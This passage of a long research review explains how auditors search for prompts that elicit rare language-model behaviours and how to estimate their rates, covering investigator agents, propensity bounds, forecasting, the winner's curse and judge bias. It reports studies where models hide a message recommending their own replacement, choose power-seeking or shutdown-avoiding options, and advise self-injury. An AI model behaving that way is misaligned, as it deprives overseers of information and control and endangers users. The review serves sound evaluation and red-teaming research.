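4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty on prompts that the earlier investigators would have written.

Li and colleagues added the penalty because DPO often settled on a single trick. To produce the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator would tell the target to repeat that phrase. The trick works for almost any output, so it says nothing interesting about the target. In later rounds, the reward is

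log p(y | x) − λ log r(x | y)

where r is a mixture of the investigators trained so far.

In an invented example with λ = 0.5, the instruction to repeat the phrase might have log p(y | x) = −0.2 and log r(x | y) = −4, for a reward of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. Another prompt, "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", might have log p(y | x) = −1 and log r(x | y) = −40, for a reward of −1 + 20 = 19. The second prompt gets a much higher reward although it is less likely to produce the phrase. The investigator that learns to write such prompts then joins the mixture, so the next round has to find a different kind of prompt.

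This procedure is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, which improves a solution by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem and mixing the answer into the solution so far. Here the full objective is

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ H(r) − β₂ H(r, p)

The first term rewards prompts that work. H(r) is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, so the second term rewards variety. The last term rewards fluency by penalising H(r, p), which is high when the target assigns the prompts low probability as text.

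If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt with the probability p(x | y) that it was the text before y, according to the target's own probabilities. This would suit an auditor well, because common causes of a behaviour would come up more often than freakish ones. But in the main test, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. The best investigator then has

r(x | y) ∝ [p(y | x) p(x)^0.1]^(1/0.6)

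so p(x) has an exponent of only 1/6. If two prompts work equally well and one is a million times less probable as text, the investigator should still write it a tenth as often as the other. These weights favour strong prompts over likely ones.

The penalty made the prompts more varied. Their entropy was 0.90 after step 2, fell to 0.40 after ordinary DPO, and was 1.43 for the final mixture. The mixture's prompts were less effective on average than DPO's, but the best of several prompts was more effective.

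An auditor looking for a general behaviour supplies a rubric, which is a written question that a judge model answers about the reply. One model writes replies that satisfy the rubric, and another writes prompts meant to elicit those replies. Searching for prompts directly using the judge's scores worked much worse in early experiments.

The hallucination experiment used 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One wrong answer is that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. A curious user could easily ask that question. Another is that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and Llama continued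 the story. The judge counted that as a hallucination, though it looks more like ordinary fiction.

The personality experiment used 3,804 descriptions of behaviour from the DSM-5, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. The table shows the share of descriptions or wrong answers for which the best of 25 prompts succeeded.

| Investigator | Hallucinations | Personality behaviours |
|---|---|---|
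| Trained only to predict prompts | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| With the full Frank-Wolfe method | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Combining the 75 prompts from three rounds raised the hallucination figure to 93%. These rates are high partly because one success is enough. If attempts were independent, prompts that worked only 7% of the time would produce at least one success in 25 attempts about 84% of the time. The investigator trained only to predict prompts, with no reward for producing the behaviour, came within six points of the full method, so most of the success seems to come from making many well-informed guesses.

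The personality results are harder to interpret. Under one rubric, the judge checks whether the reply suggests that "the subject" has intrusive thoughts and suppresses them with repetitive actions. Llama could satisfy this by playing a character with those symptoms, as with the persona searches. Llama 3.1 8B was also the judge in both experiments, and a model that small may well misjudge difficult cases.

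### A lower bound for very rare replies

An investigator can learn only if rewards differ between prompts. If a prompt produces a behaviour once in 100,000 replies, it takes about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With a thousand samples, the prompt will almost certainly look the same as one that never produces it.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, developed the propensity bound (PRBO) to deal with this. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, that a separate proposal model makes the reward smoother. This model writes replies that show the behaviour, and the method then calculates how likely the target model was to write them.

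Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the target's probability of giving reply y, q(y) the proposal model's probability, and s(y) the judge's mark, from 0 to 1. The auditor wants E_p[s], the average mark of the target's replies. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

E_p[s] = Σ p(y) s(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y) s(y) / q(y)] = E_q[p s / q]

as long as q covers every reply with a mark above zero. (If it misses some, the right-hand side is too low, which is safe for a lower bound.) Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Therefore

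log E_p[s] ≥ E_q[log s + log p − log q]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. An auditor can estimate it by sampling from the proposal model, where every reply can be informative, instead of waiting for the target to produce a rare reply.

Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and each scores 1. The target model gives reply A eight times in a million and reply B twice in a million, so the true rate is 10 per million. The proposal model gives each reply half the time.

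| Reply | p | q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 per million | 0.5 | 16 per million |
| B | 2 per million | 0.5 | 4 per million |

The bound is the exponential of the average logarithm of the last column, which is the geometric mean, √(16 × 4) = 8 per million. If the proposal model wrote A 80% of the time and B 20%, both ratios would be 10 per million and the bound would equal the true rate.

The bound can also be far too low. Suppose half the proposal model's replies are a third text, C, which shows the behaviour but which the target would write only once in a trillion times. Even if the other half has A and B in the right proportions, the bound drops to about 0.006 per million. The proposal model therefore has to write replies the target is likely to write. The marks also need a small positive minimum, because a zero for any reply the proposal model writes would push the bound to minus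 infinity.

The bound can distinguish a prompt with a rate of 10 per million from one with a rate of 0.1 per million, even though a thousand direct samples from either would probably contain no examples of the behaviour. But the ranking depends partly on how well the proposal model imitates the target under each prompt. An auditor also estimates the bound from a limited number of samples, so an estimate can be too high by chance. This is especially likely for the winning prompt, because the search chose it for its high score.

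3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page on Transluce reports that the lab used the bound to train investigators on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found models encouraging self-harm in response to seemingly ordinary prompts. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as a depressed and anxious user, and Qwen advised self-injury as a reminder of being alive. She adds that such searches don't show how likely these situations are in the real world.

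Transluce later measured how often models repeat the behaviour that its searches find. For *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six recent open models. They used access to the model's internals to evolve some prompts towards a behaviour, and found others by generating and testing large numbers of prompts. One model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Another made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout.

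The researchers then sampled many new replies for each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others consistently. This is stronger evidence than a single bad reply, because the researchers had picked the prompts before seeing these replies. The rates still apply only to the prompts in the catalogue, which were the search's successes rather than a representative sample of what users write.

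The searches also revealed mistakes in the rubrics. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts the search found, then revised each rubric until the judge agreed with the human labels.

### Estimating the rate for one prompt

An auditor who has found a worrying prompt may want to know how often it produces the behaviour, instead of only a lower bound. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which also takes replies from a proposal model but averages the ratio p s / q rather than its logarithm. In the example with replies A and B, the ratios of 16 and 4 per million average to 10 per million, which is the true rate.

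This estimate is correct on average, but it can be unreliable. Suppose the proposal model writes A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. There is about a 90% chance that 100 samples contain no B, and the estimate is then 8 per million. If B appears once, its ratio is so large that the estimate jumps to 28 per million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and creates its proposal models by slightly changing the target's weights. The propensity bound averages logarithms, so large ratios affect it less. This makes it useful for guiding a search, even though it is biased downwards.

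*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the target model itself rather than a proposal model, and uses more of its sampling budget on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate by adding up the target's probabilities for all the different harmful replies it has found. In the example, finding A alone proves that the rate is at least 8 per million, whatever method found it. The guarantee depends on correctly judging whether each reply is harmful, and the total may be far too low if a model can express the same harmful advice in millions of ways.

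### Forecasting from a small test

A high rate for one prompt still doesn't show how often users will meet the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this problem without optimising any prompts. They measure p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a small sample, then forecast its highest value in a much larger sample from the same source.

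They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − Π (1 − p(xᵢ))

The total risk across many prompts can be high even if the risk from the worst single prompt is tiny. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

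The forecast begins by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores ln S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n and

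−ln n = a Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small test, then put in a larger n. Converting the score back to a probability shows that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast cuts it by a third of its remaining size for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

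| One prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of replies, although no prompt in the test was likely to reach even 0.1%.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They then asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. They compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 system prompts with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

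The forecast's average error was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, highlights this result. But these averages include questions on which the small test had already found a system prompt that made the model prefer the misaligned option. Without those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was therefore much smaller when the test had found nothing, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

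The researchers also forecast how likely models were to give a specific piece of hazardous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, though the simpler method's average error was a factor of 250. The method usually erred on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

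Only ten prompts determine the line, so chance has a large effect on the result. The forecast also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test's queries. Language models wrote both sets in these experiments, which therefore show that the method works on a larger number of similar prompts, but not that it works on queries from real users. An auditor with a representative sample of a product's traffic could better forecast how often a behaviour would occur in use.

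### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, argue that fixed tests miss rare failures, while prompt searches find exact wordings that real users are unlikely to write. They try to find rare failures that realistic queries could trigger by searching for a category of queries instead, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles.

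To score a category, a query generator trained on real conversations writes many different queries that fit it, and the target model answers them. A reward model rates how badly each answer violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." Another model identifies queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search can favour more surprising failures. The category's score is the average over its queries, so one strange wording can't raise it much on its own.

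Rahn and colleagues use two search algorithms. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write higher-scoring categories. It doesn't train the query generator, so the queries stay natural and varied. Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the worst-scoring conversations and has a language model describe what their queries have in common. It then tests queries from random categories and from versions of the current category with some features removed. The most successful queries are added to the pool.

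The researchers tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both algorithms found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries, and Query-Category Iteration usually improved faster.

Some of the failures came from ordinary questions. One model, asked to predict the future of technology, replied that AI would rule humanity. Another, asked about the disadvantages of Paris, warned of "aggressive migrants". A request for funny names of academic courses for women produced sexist jokes. Queries about technological timelines were far more likely to lead to claims of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and also asked for an ordered list.

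These results support the auditors' view better than garbled prompts do, because many people could write a query that fits one of the categories. But the score is a reward model's average mark, not the share of replies that a person would call a violation. A category can also become so specific that hardly any real query fits it. And since the principles come from Anthropic, a reply from Llama or GPT-4.1 Mini that violates them doesn't necessarily break the rules of the model's own developer, although most developers would presumably object to the sexist jokes.

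### From a found prompt to a rate in use

The methods support different conclusions, even when they find the same behaviour.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What an auditor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | The behaviour exists for one prompt | Whether anyone would write the prompt |
| Investigator agents | The behaviour exists for a readable prompt, if the judge is right | How often it recurs, and how common such prompts are |
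| Propensity bound | A minimum average mark for one prompt, apart from sampling error | How far the true figure is above the minimum, and how common the prompt is |
| Importance sampling | An estimated rate for one prompt | How common the prompt is |
| Forecasting | An estimated risk for a larger sample of similar prompts | Whether real queries resemble the sample |
| Abstractive red-teaming | An average score for a category of queries | The share of replies that are violations, and how common the category is |

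*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Moving from a failure to an estimate is easier with a category of queries than with an exact prompt. Suppose a developer's logs show that one query in 50,000 fits a category, and people who check the replies find violations in 20% of them. The category then contributes four violations per million queries. This is a lower bound on the overall rate in use, because other categories can only add to it. An exact prompt may never appear in the logs, and its violation rate is informative only if similar wordings have similar effects.

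Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour in real user data where it is available, and otherwise building realistic simulated users. Outside auditors often don't have this data, so they may have to report how often the behaviour occurs for a prompt or category and leave the developer to work out how many people it affects.

Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. They add that it can also miss behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or by getting stuck. Dai and colleagues' search for neuroticism on Mistral apparently got stuck. The strongest behaviour a search finds may therefore be weaker than the strongest a user could meet.

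## The view that search creates much of what it reports

A search that gets stuck understates how strongly a model shows a trait, but sceptics worry more about overstatement. They argue that a search over hundreds of prompts can return an impressive result even when the prompts make little difference to the model's behaviour. The winning prompt may have scored highest by chance or by exploiting the judge model's mistakes, and a high questionnaire score may not predict how the model acts. Chance is the easiest of these problems to correct.

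### The luck of the winner

Suppose a search tries 200 prompts and, under every one of them, the model shows the trait on half of all the questions anyone could ask. The researcher scores each prompt on 50 questions. Some prompts happen to do well on their 50, so the scores spread around 0.50 with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

The highest of 200 values from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt should therefore score about 0.50 + 2.75 × 0.071, or 0.69. The researcher seems to have raised the trait by 19 points, but the same prompt will score about 0.50 on new questions.

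The table gives the winner's expected score for other searches in which every prompt has a true rate of 0.50.

| Prompts tried | 50 questions each | 200 questions each | 800 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the inflation, and cutting the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10 also about halves it. Real searches usually score every prompt on the same questions, which reduces the inflation because part of the luck is then common to all the prompts.

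Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01.

In most searches, some prompts really are better than others, so the winner's lead is a mixture of luck and merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a rule from animal and plant breeding to this case. If s² is the variance of the prompts' true scores and e² is the variance due to luck, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is, on average,

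h² = s² / (s² + e²)

In the example above, s is zero, so none of the lead is real. If the true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.071, half of the lead would be real.

Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions and solving maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of new versions were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to keep a lucky one. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Established optimisers had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated its improvement by as much as 26 points, and MIPROv2's by as much as 7. (Agrawal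 and colleagues' comparison of the two used separate test questions, which avoids this error.)

The gain from a prompt search can be smaller than luck alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied prompts for detecting toxic comments and scored each prompt by its accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best of 36 prompts improved on the original by 1.9 percentage points. To estimate the gain from luck alone, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The highest remaining gain averaged 2.7 points across the resamples.

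However, a gain on another task, detecting contradictions, passed the same test. On a third task, covering six languages, the usual measure understated an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the reported gain was only 2.4 points because German then became the worst.

The main remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data, whether or not any training takes place, so prompt searches need this check too. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

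When a search looks for a single prompt that produces a behaviour, the equivalent is to sample fresh replies to the winning prompt, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for WeirdChat. Researchers should also report how many prompts they tried, so that readers can work out what luck would have produced. If questions are scarce, researchers can split them in several ways, repeat the selection for each split, and score the winners on the questions left out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such method, SIREN. In a test on maths questions, its estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of the correct figure.

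With these precautions, the argument is much weaker against large effects. On a test as long as Dai and colleagues', luck might move a score by two or three points. That can't explain why their searched persona scored twice as high for neuroticism as the best fixed prompt, but it could easily explain the tiny lead on conscientiousness.

### Circular analysis

Held-out questions don't help if the researcher has already adjusted the whole experiment until it gave a striking result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to draw conclusions. In its example, researchers sort neurons by how active they were before a treatment. After the treatment, the quiet neurons are more active and the active ones less so. This could happen without any treatment, because some neurons were quiet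 or active only by chance.

Safety tests are vulnerable to the same mistake. Suppose a researcher suspects that models misbehave when someone threatens to replace them. She writes ten versions of a scenario with such a threat and runs each one 50 times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in every version, the worst version will show about 5% on average. She then removes the threat from that version, runs it again and sees about 2%. The threat appears to have more than doubled the rate, although it had no effect.

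In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when they studied what makes models take actions that people would disapprove of. Their first scenarios usually produced no such actions, so they had to revise the scenarios until some appeared.

They took two precautions. First, they tested each revision on random combinations of the factors they planned to study, not just on the combination they thought most likely to cause misbehaviour. In the example, half of the trial runs would have had no threat, so a lucky version would have looked equally bad with and without the threat. Second, they chose the trial models at random so that the scenarios wouldn't be tuned to one model's weaknesses.

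The final study had 11 scenarios, 23 models and 628,653 samples. In one scenario, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve some goal of the model's, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They then fitted a logistic regression,

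odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, each c is the effect of one factor, and b sets the base rate for a model and scenario. Odds make changes in rare and common behaviour comparable, since a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50% both roughly double them.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the balance didn't clearly shift as models became more capable. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting its goals in conflict with people's, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it whether to act independently. Where a stated goal or a conflict of goals had a significant effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence that models weren't acting mainly for the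 consequences. (The scenarios often conveyed this factor more subtly than the threats and conflicts.)

The precautions make the comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the rates of misbehaviour still aren't typical of ordinary use, because Järviniemi and colleagues chose scenarios that produced misbehaviour. Responses from some models, especially those in the Claude 4.5 family, also included remarks that the scenario might be a test.

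### Which questions do the scoring

Scoring questions affect the outcome in another way, because a different set can lead the search to a different prompt. Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran OPRO on two sets of maths problems and one of graduate-level science questions, changing only how they picked the scoring questions. One method picks a representative set S by maximising

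F(S) = Σ max sim(i, j)

where the sum runs over every available question j, and the maximum is its similarity to the closest question i in S. Another picks the questions on which the model states the lowest confidence, and a third combines representativeness with difficulty. The table gives the average test scores for small sets and for sets two to three and a half times as large.

| Choice of scoring questions | Small sets | Large sets |
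|---|---|---|
| No search | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Random | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Representative | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Representative, favouring hard questions | 67.8 | 66.4 |

Small, well-chosen sets of scoring questions did as well as much larger random ones. On the science questions, the combined method found a prompt with 37.4% accuracy using 20 scoring questions, compared with 34.8% using 40. But that difference is only about five correct answers, and Nian and colleagues compared seven methods, so the top score may be inflated by chance (the winner's curse).

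Deliberately hard questions may help a search tell prompts apart, but they can't show how well the winning prompt performs in general. The equivalent for a trait search would be situations in which the model is close to choosing either way. These might reveal small differences between prompts, but they would exaggerate a prompt's effect in everyday situations.

### Questionnaires and conduct

A prompt can raise a questionnaire score on any number of held-out questions without changing what the model does elsewhere. Several studies have compared how models describe themselves with how they behave.

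In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, with a penalty for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, and the best reached 82%.

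In the same study, prompting the model with an agreeable persona clearly made its questionnaire answers more agreeable, but mostly didn't change its tendency to give in to the user. A persona with strong self-control had no reliable effect on risk-taking. This is the sceptics' best evidence because it concerns the effect of a prompt, not just differences between models.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched behaviour to the questionnaire more closely by turning 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all the human annotators preferred to wait. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale,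 but in situations that divided human opinion, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one option, so they couldn't give the cautious reply of weighing up both.

Human personality tests may not suit language models, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The models' answers were consistent and fell into five factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the correlation between self-reported verbosity and the number of words the models wrote was only 0.12.

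A good reply is that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the exact behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about as high as in people, but the Big Five traits still predicted nothing.

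Much of that success disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the model had been following its own earlier answers. For honesty, measured by how well the model judged its own confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Overall, just two of the 11 models kept a clear link between how they described themselves and how they behaved. Personas made models describe themselves more consistently across conversations but didn't restore that link.

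These results count most against searches that maximise self-ratings. Dai and colleagues' score comes from choices between actions, which are closer to conduct than self-ratings are, although picking an action from a list is still easier than carrying it out. Bai and colleagues' reflections changed the stories a model wrote and reduced its moral violations, so some prompts affect more than questionnaire answers. The personas that failed in Han and colleagues' tests came from lists of trait words, without any search. A card game also offers few cues about how a self-controlled character would play, which may matter too. For now, a persona's effect on one task is weak evidence about its effect on another.

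### Answering to look good

Models also tend to answer personality tests in ways that make them look good. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models overstated their extraversion and understated their neuroticism. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier research which found that this happens when models infer that someone is evaluating them, and that newer models do it more.

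Current chatbots' scores fit this pattern. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. The scores alone don't prove that GPT-5 was presenting itself favourably, because its developers trained it to be pleasant and it may really be more agreeable than most people.

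Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far a wish to impress can move the scores. They gave nine models the same 50 invented personas and had them answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the size of the effect is

d = (average change in score) / (standard deviation of the changes)

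with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive number always means a more flattering answer. On ordinary rating scales, the effect was consistently large. It was much smaller when the models had to compare two statements that were about equally flattering but concerned different traits, such as being kind and being organised. A respondent who wants to look good gains nothing by preferring either one. The paired format still recovered most of the differences between the personas.

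Comparisons with an unprompted model are harder to interpret if that model gives flattering answers about itself. A persona that raises neuroticism may then work partly by stopping those answers, so the size of the rise depends on how flattering they were as well as on the persona. A search could use paired statements for its score, but this would remove only one source of error.

### Pleasing the judge

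When a judge model does the scoring, a search can find prompts that exploit its errors. The judge's error is the difference between its score and how strongly people would say the reply shows the trait. If this error is random, it acts like the luck in the 200-prompt example, and scoring new replies corrects it. But a judge that overrates exclamation marks will do so on both the search questions and the held-out questions, so the usual held-out test won't reveal that the winning prompt's score is inflated.

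In an invented continuation of the extraversion search, people grade some of the winners as a check.

| Round | Judge's mark | People's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

Early on, the search finds more sociable characters, and both scores rise. There is a limit to how extraverted a reply can be, but the search can keep adding exclamation marks. By round 25, the replies contain so many that people no longer find the character convincing. This is over-optimisation, where the search keeps raising a score that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. *Decision System Engineering* summarises the same pattern in earlier work on choosing the best of n outputs. The reward used for the choice kept rising, while a more trustworthy measure peaked and then fell.

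Real judge models have biases of this kind. In Contreras's study, judge models' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so a search for verbosity could raise the judges' ratings simply by making replies longer. The result for responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, is more worrying. The models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same replies. A researcher who checked a questionnaire only against judge models would therefore have found it reasonably accurate, even though it agreed poorly with people's ratings. The study covered only 25 models, so this difference could be due to chance.

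Defenders of trait searches reply that people can check the judge. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, had a Qwen model play fictional characters at one end or the other of a trait scale, such as joyful or miserable. Four people then read 100 of its responses without knowing which end the prompt had requested. They placed 79% of the responses clearly at one end. Individual annotators agreed with each other on 76% of responses and the judge agreed with them on 73%, so the judge was nearly as reliable as another person. This is good evidence that the traits the judge reported were recognisable in the model's responses.

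The study also reports results for a mildly selected set, the responses that the judge rated as clearly showing the requested end. People agreed with the judge on 79% of these, found 15% ambiguous and assigned 6% to the opposite end. An error rate of 6% would matter little in an average over many responses, but a search might find a prompt for which the judge makes this error on nearly every response. Geng and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't optimise any prompts against their judge.

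Human graders should therefore mark replies to the winning prompt and a random sample of replies from earlier in the search. A second judge from a different developer could provide a cheaper check, provided the search never uses its marks, though both judges might have the same biases. It also helps to give the judge an easier task than marking extraversion, because this leaves the search less to exploit. For example, Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge only had to decide which of two written actions a reply recommended, and it matched the researchers' labels in all 100 cases they checked.

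### Taking direction

Sceptics can still object when a persona's score holds up on new questions, the model's conduct changes, and people recognise the trait. They can say that the search has measured how well the model follows instructions, since a model can imitate a character without sharing its traits.

Models can often follow such direction without any search. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told GPT-4o how much risk aversion to show, on a scale from −3 to 3, and then estimated the level from its choices. Instructions to show −3 and 3 produced estimates of −2.2 and 2.4. The model was less accurate in the middle of the scale, where an instruction to show 0 produced an estimate of −1.3 that fitted its choices poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues' results also fit this view, since instructions were among the strongest influences on misbehaviour.

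A researcher could test this view by repeating the search for the opposite trait with the same budget and judge. If a search for extraversion raises the average mark from 5.4 to 8.4 and a search for introversion lowers it to 2.4, the two searches move the score equally far, and the 8.4 is no evidence that the model leans towards extraversion. If the second search lowers the mark only to 4.6, the model may be harder to move towards introversion, although the judge or the optimiser could also be worse at handling introverted characters. When the original score is close to one end of the scale, the researcher should compare changes in odds, because the score has more room to move one way than the other.

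Another control is to search on a model known to lack the trait. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one to defer to users' opinions and one to resist them, and confirm the difference with ordinary questions. They could then run the same search for sycophancy on both. If the highest-scoring prompts make both copies sycophantic on 90% of questions, the search score can't distinguish a sycophantic model from one that is only able to act that way. A very small model would be a poor control, since it might fail to act sycophantically only because it can't follow the prompt.

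The simplest control is a one-line instruction to show the trait, which nearly matched the searched persona for neuroticism on Gemma 3 27B. A fair comparison would try several such instructions on the search questions and keep the best, so that both prompts benefit from chance in the selection. Marchenko and Somov included eleven one-line edits that changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. The improvement on Amharic was larger than those edits could achieve, so a searched prompt can pass this test. When one does, the difference between its held-out score and that of the best one-line instruction is a reasonable estimate of what the search added.

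## Whether higher confidence brings more correct answers

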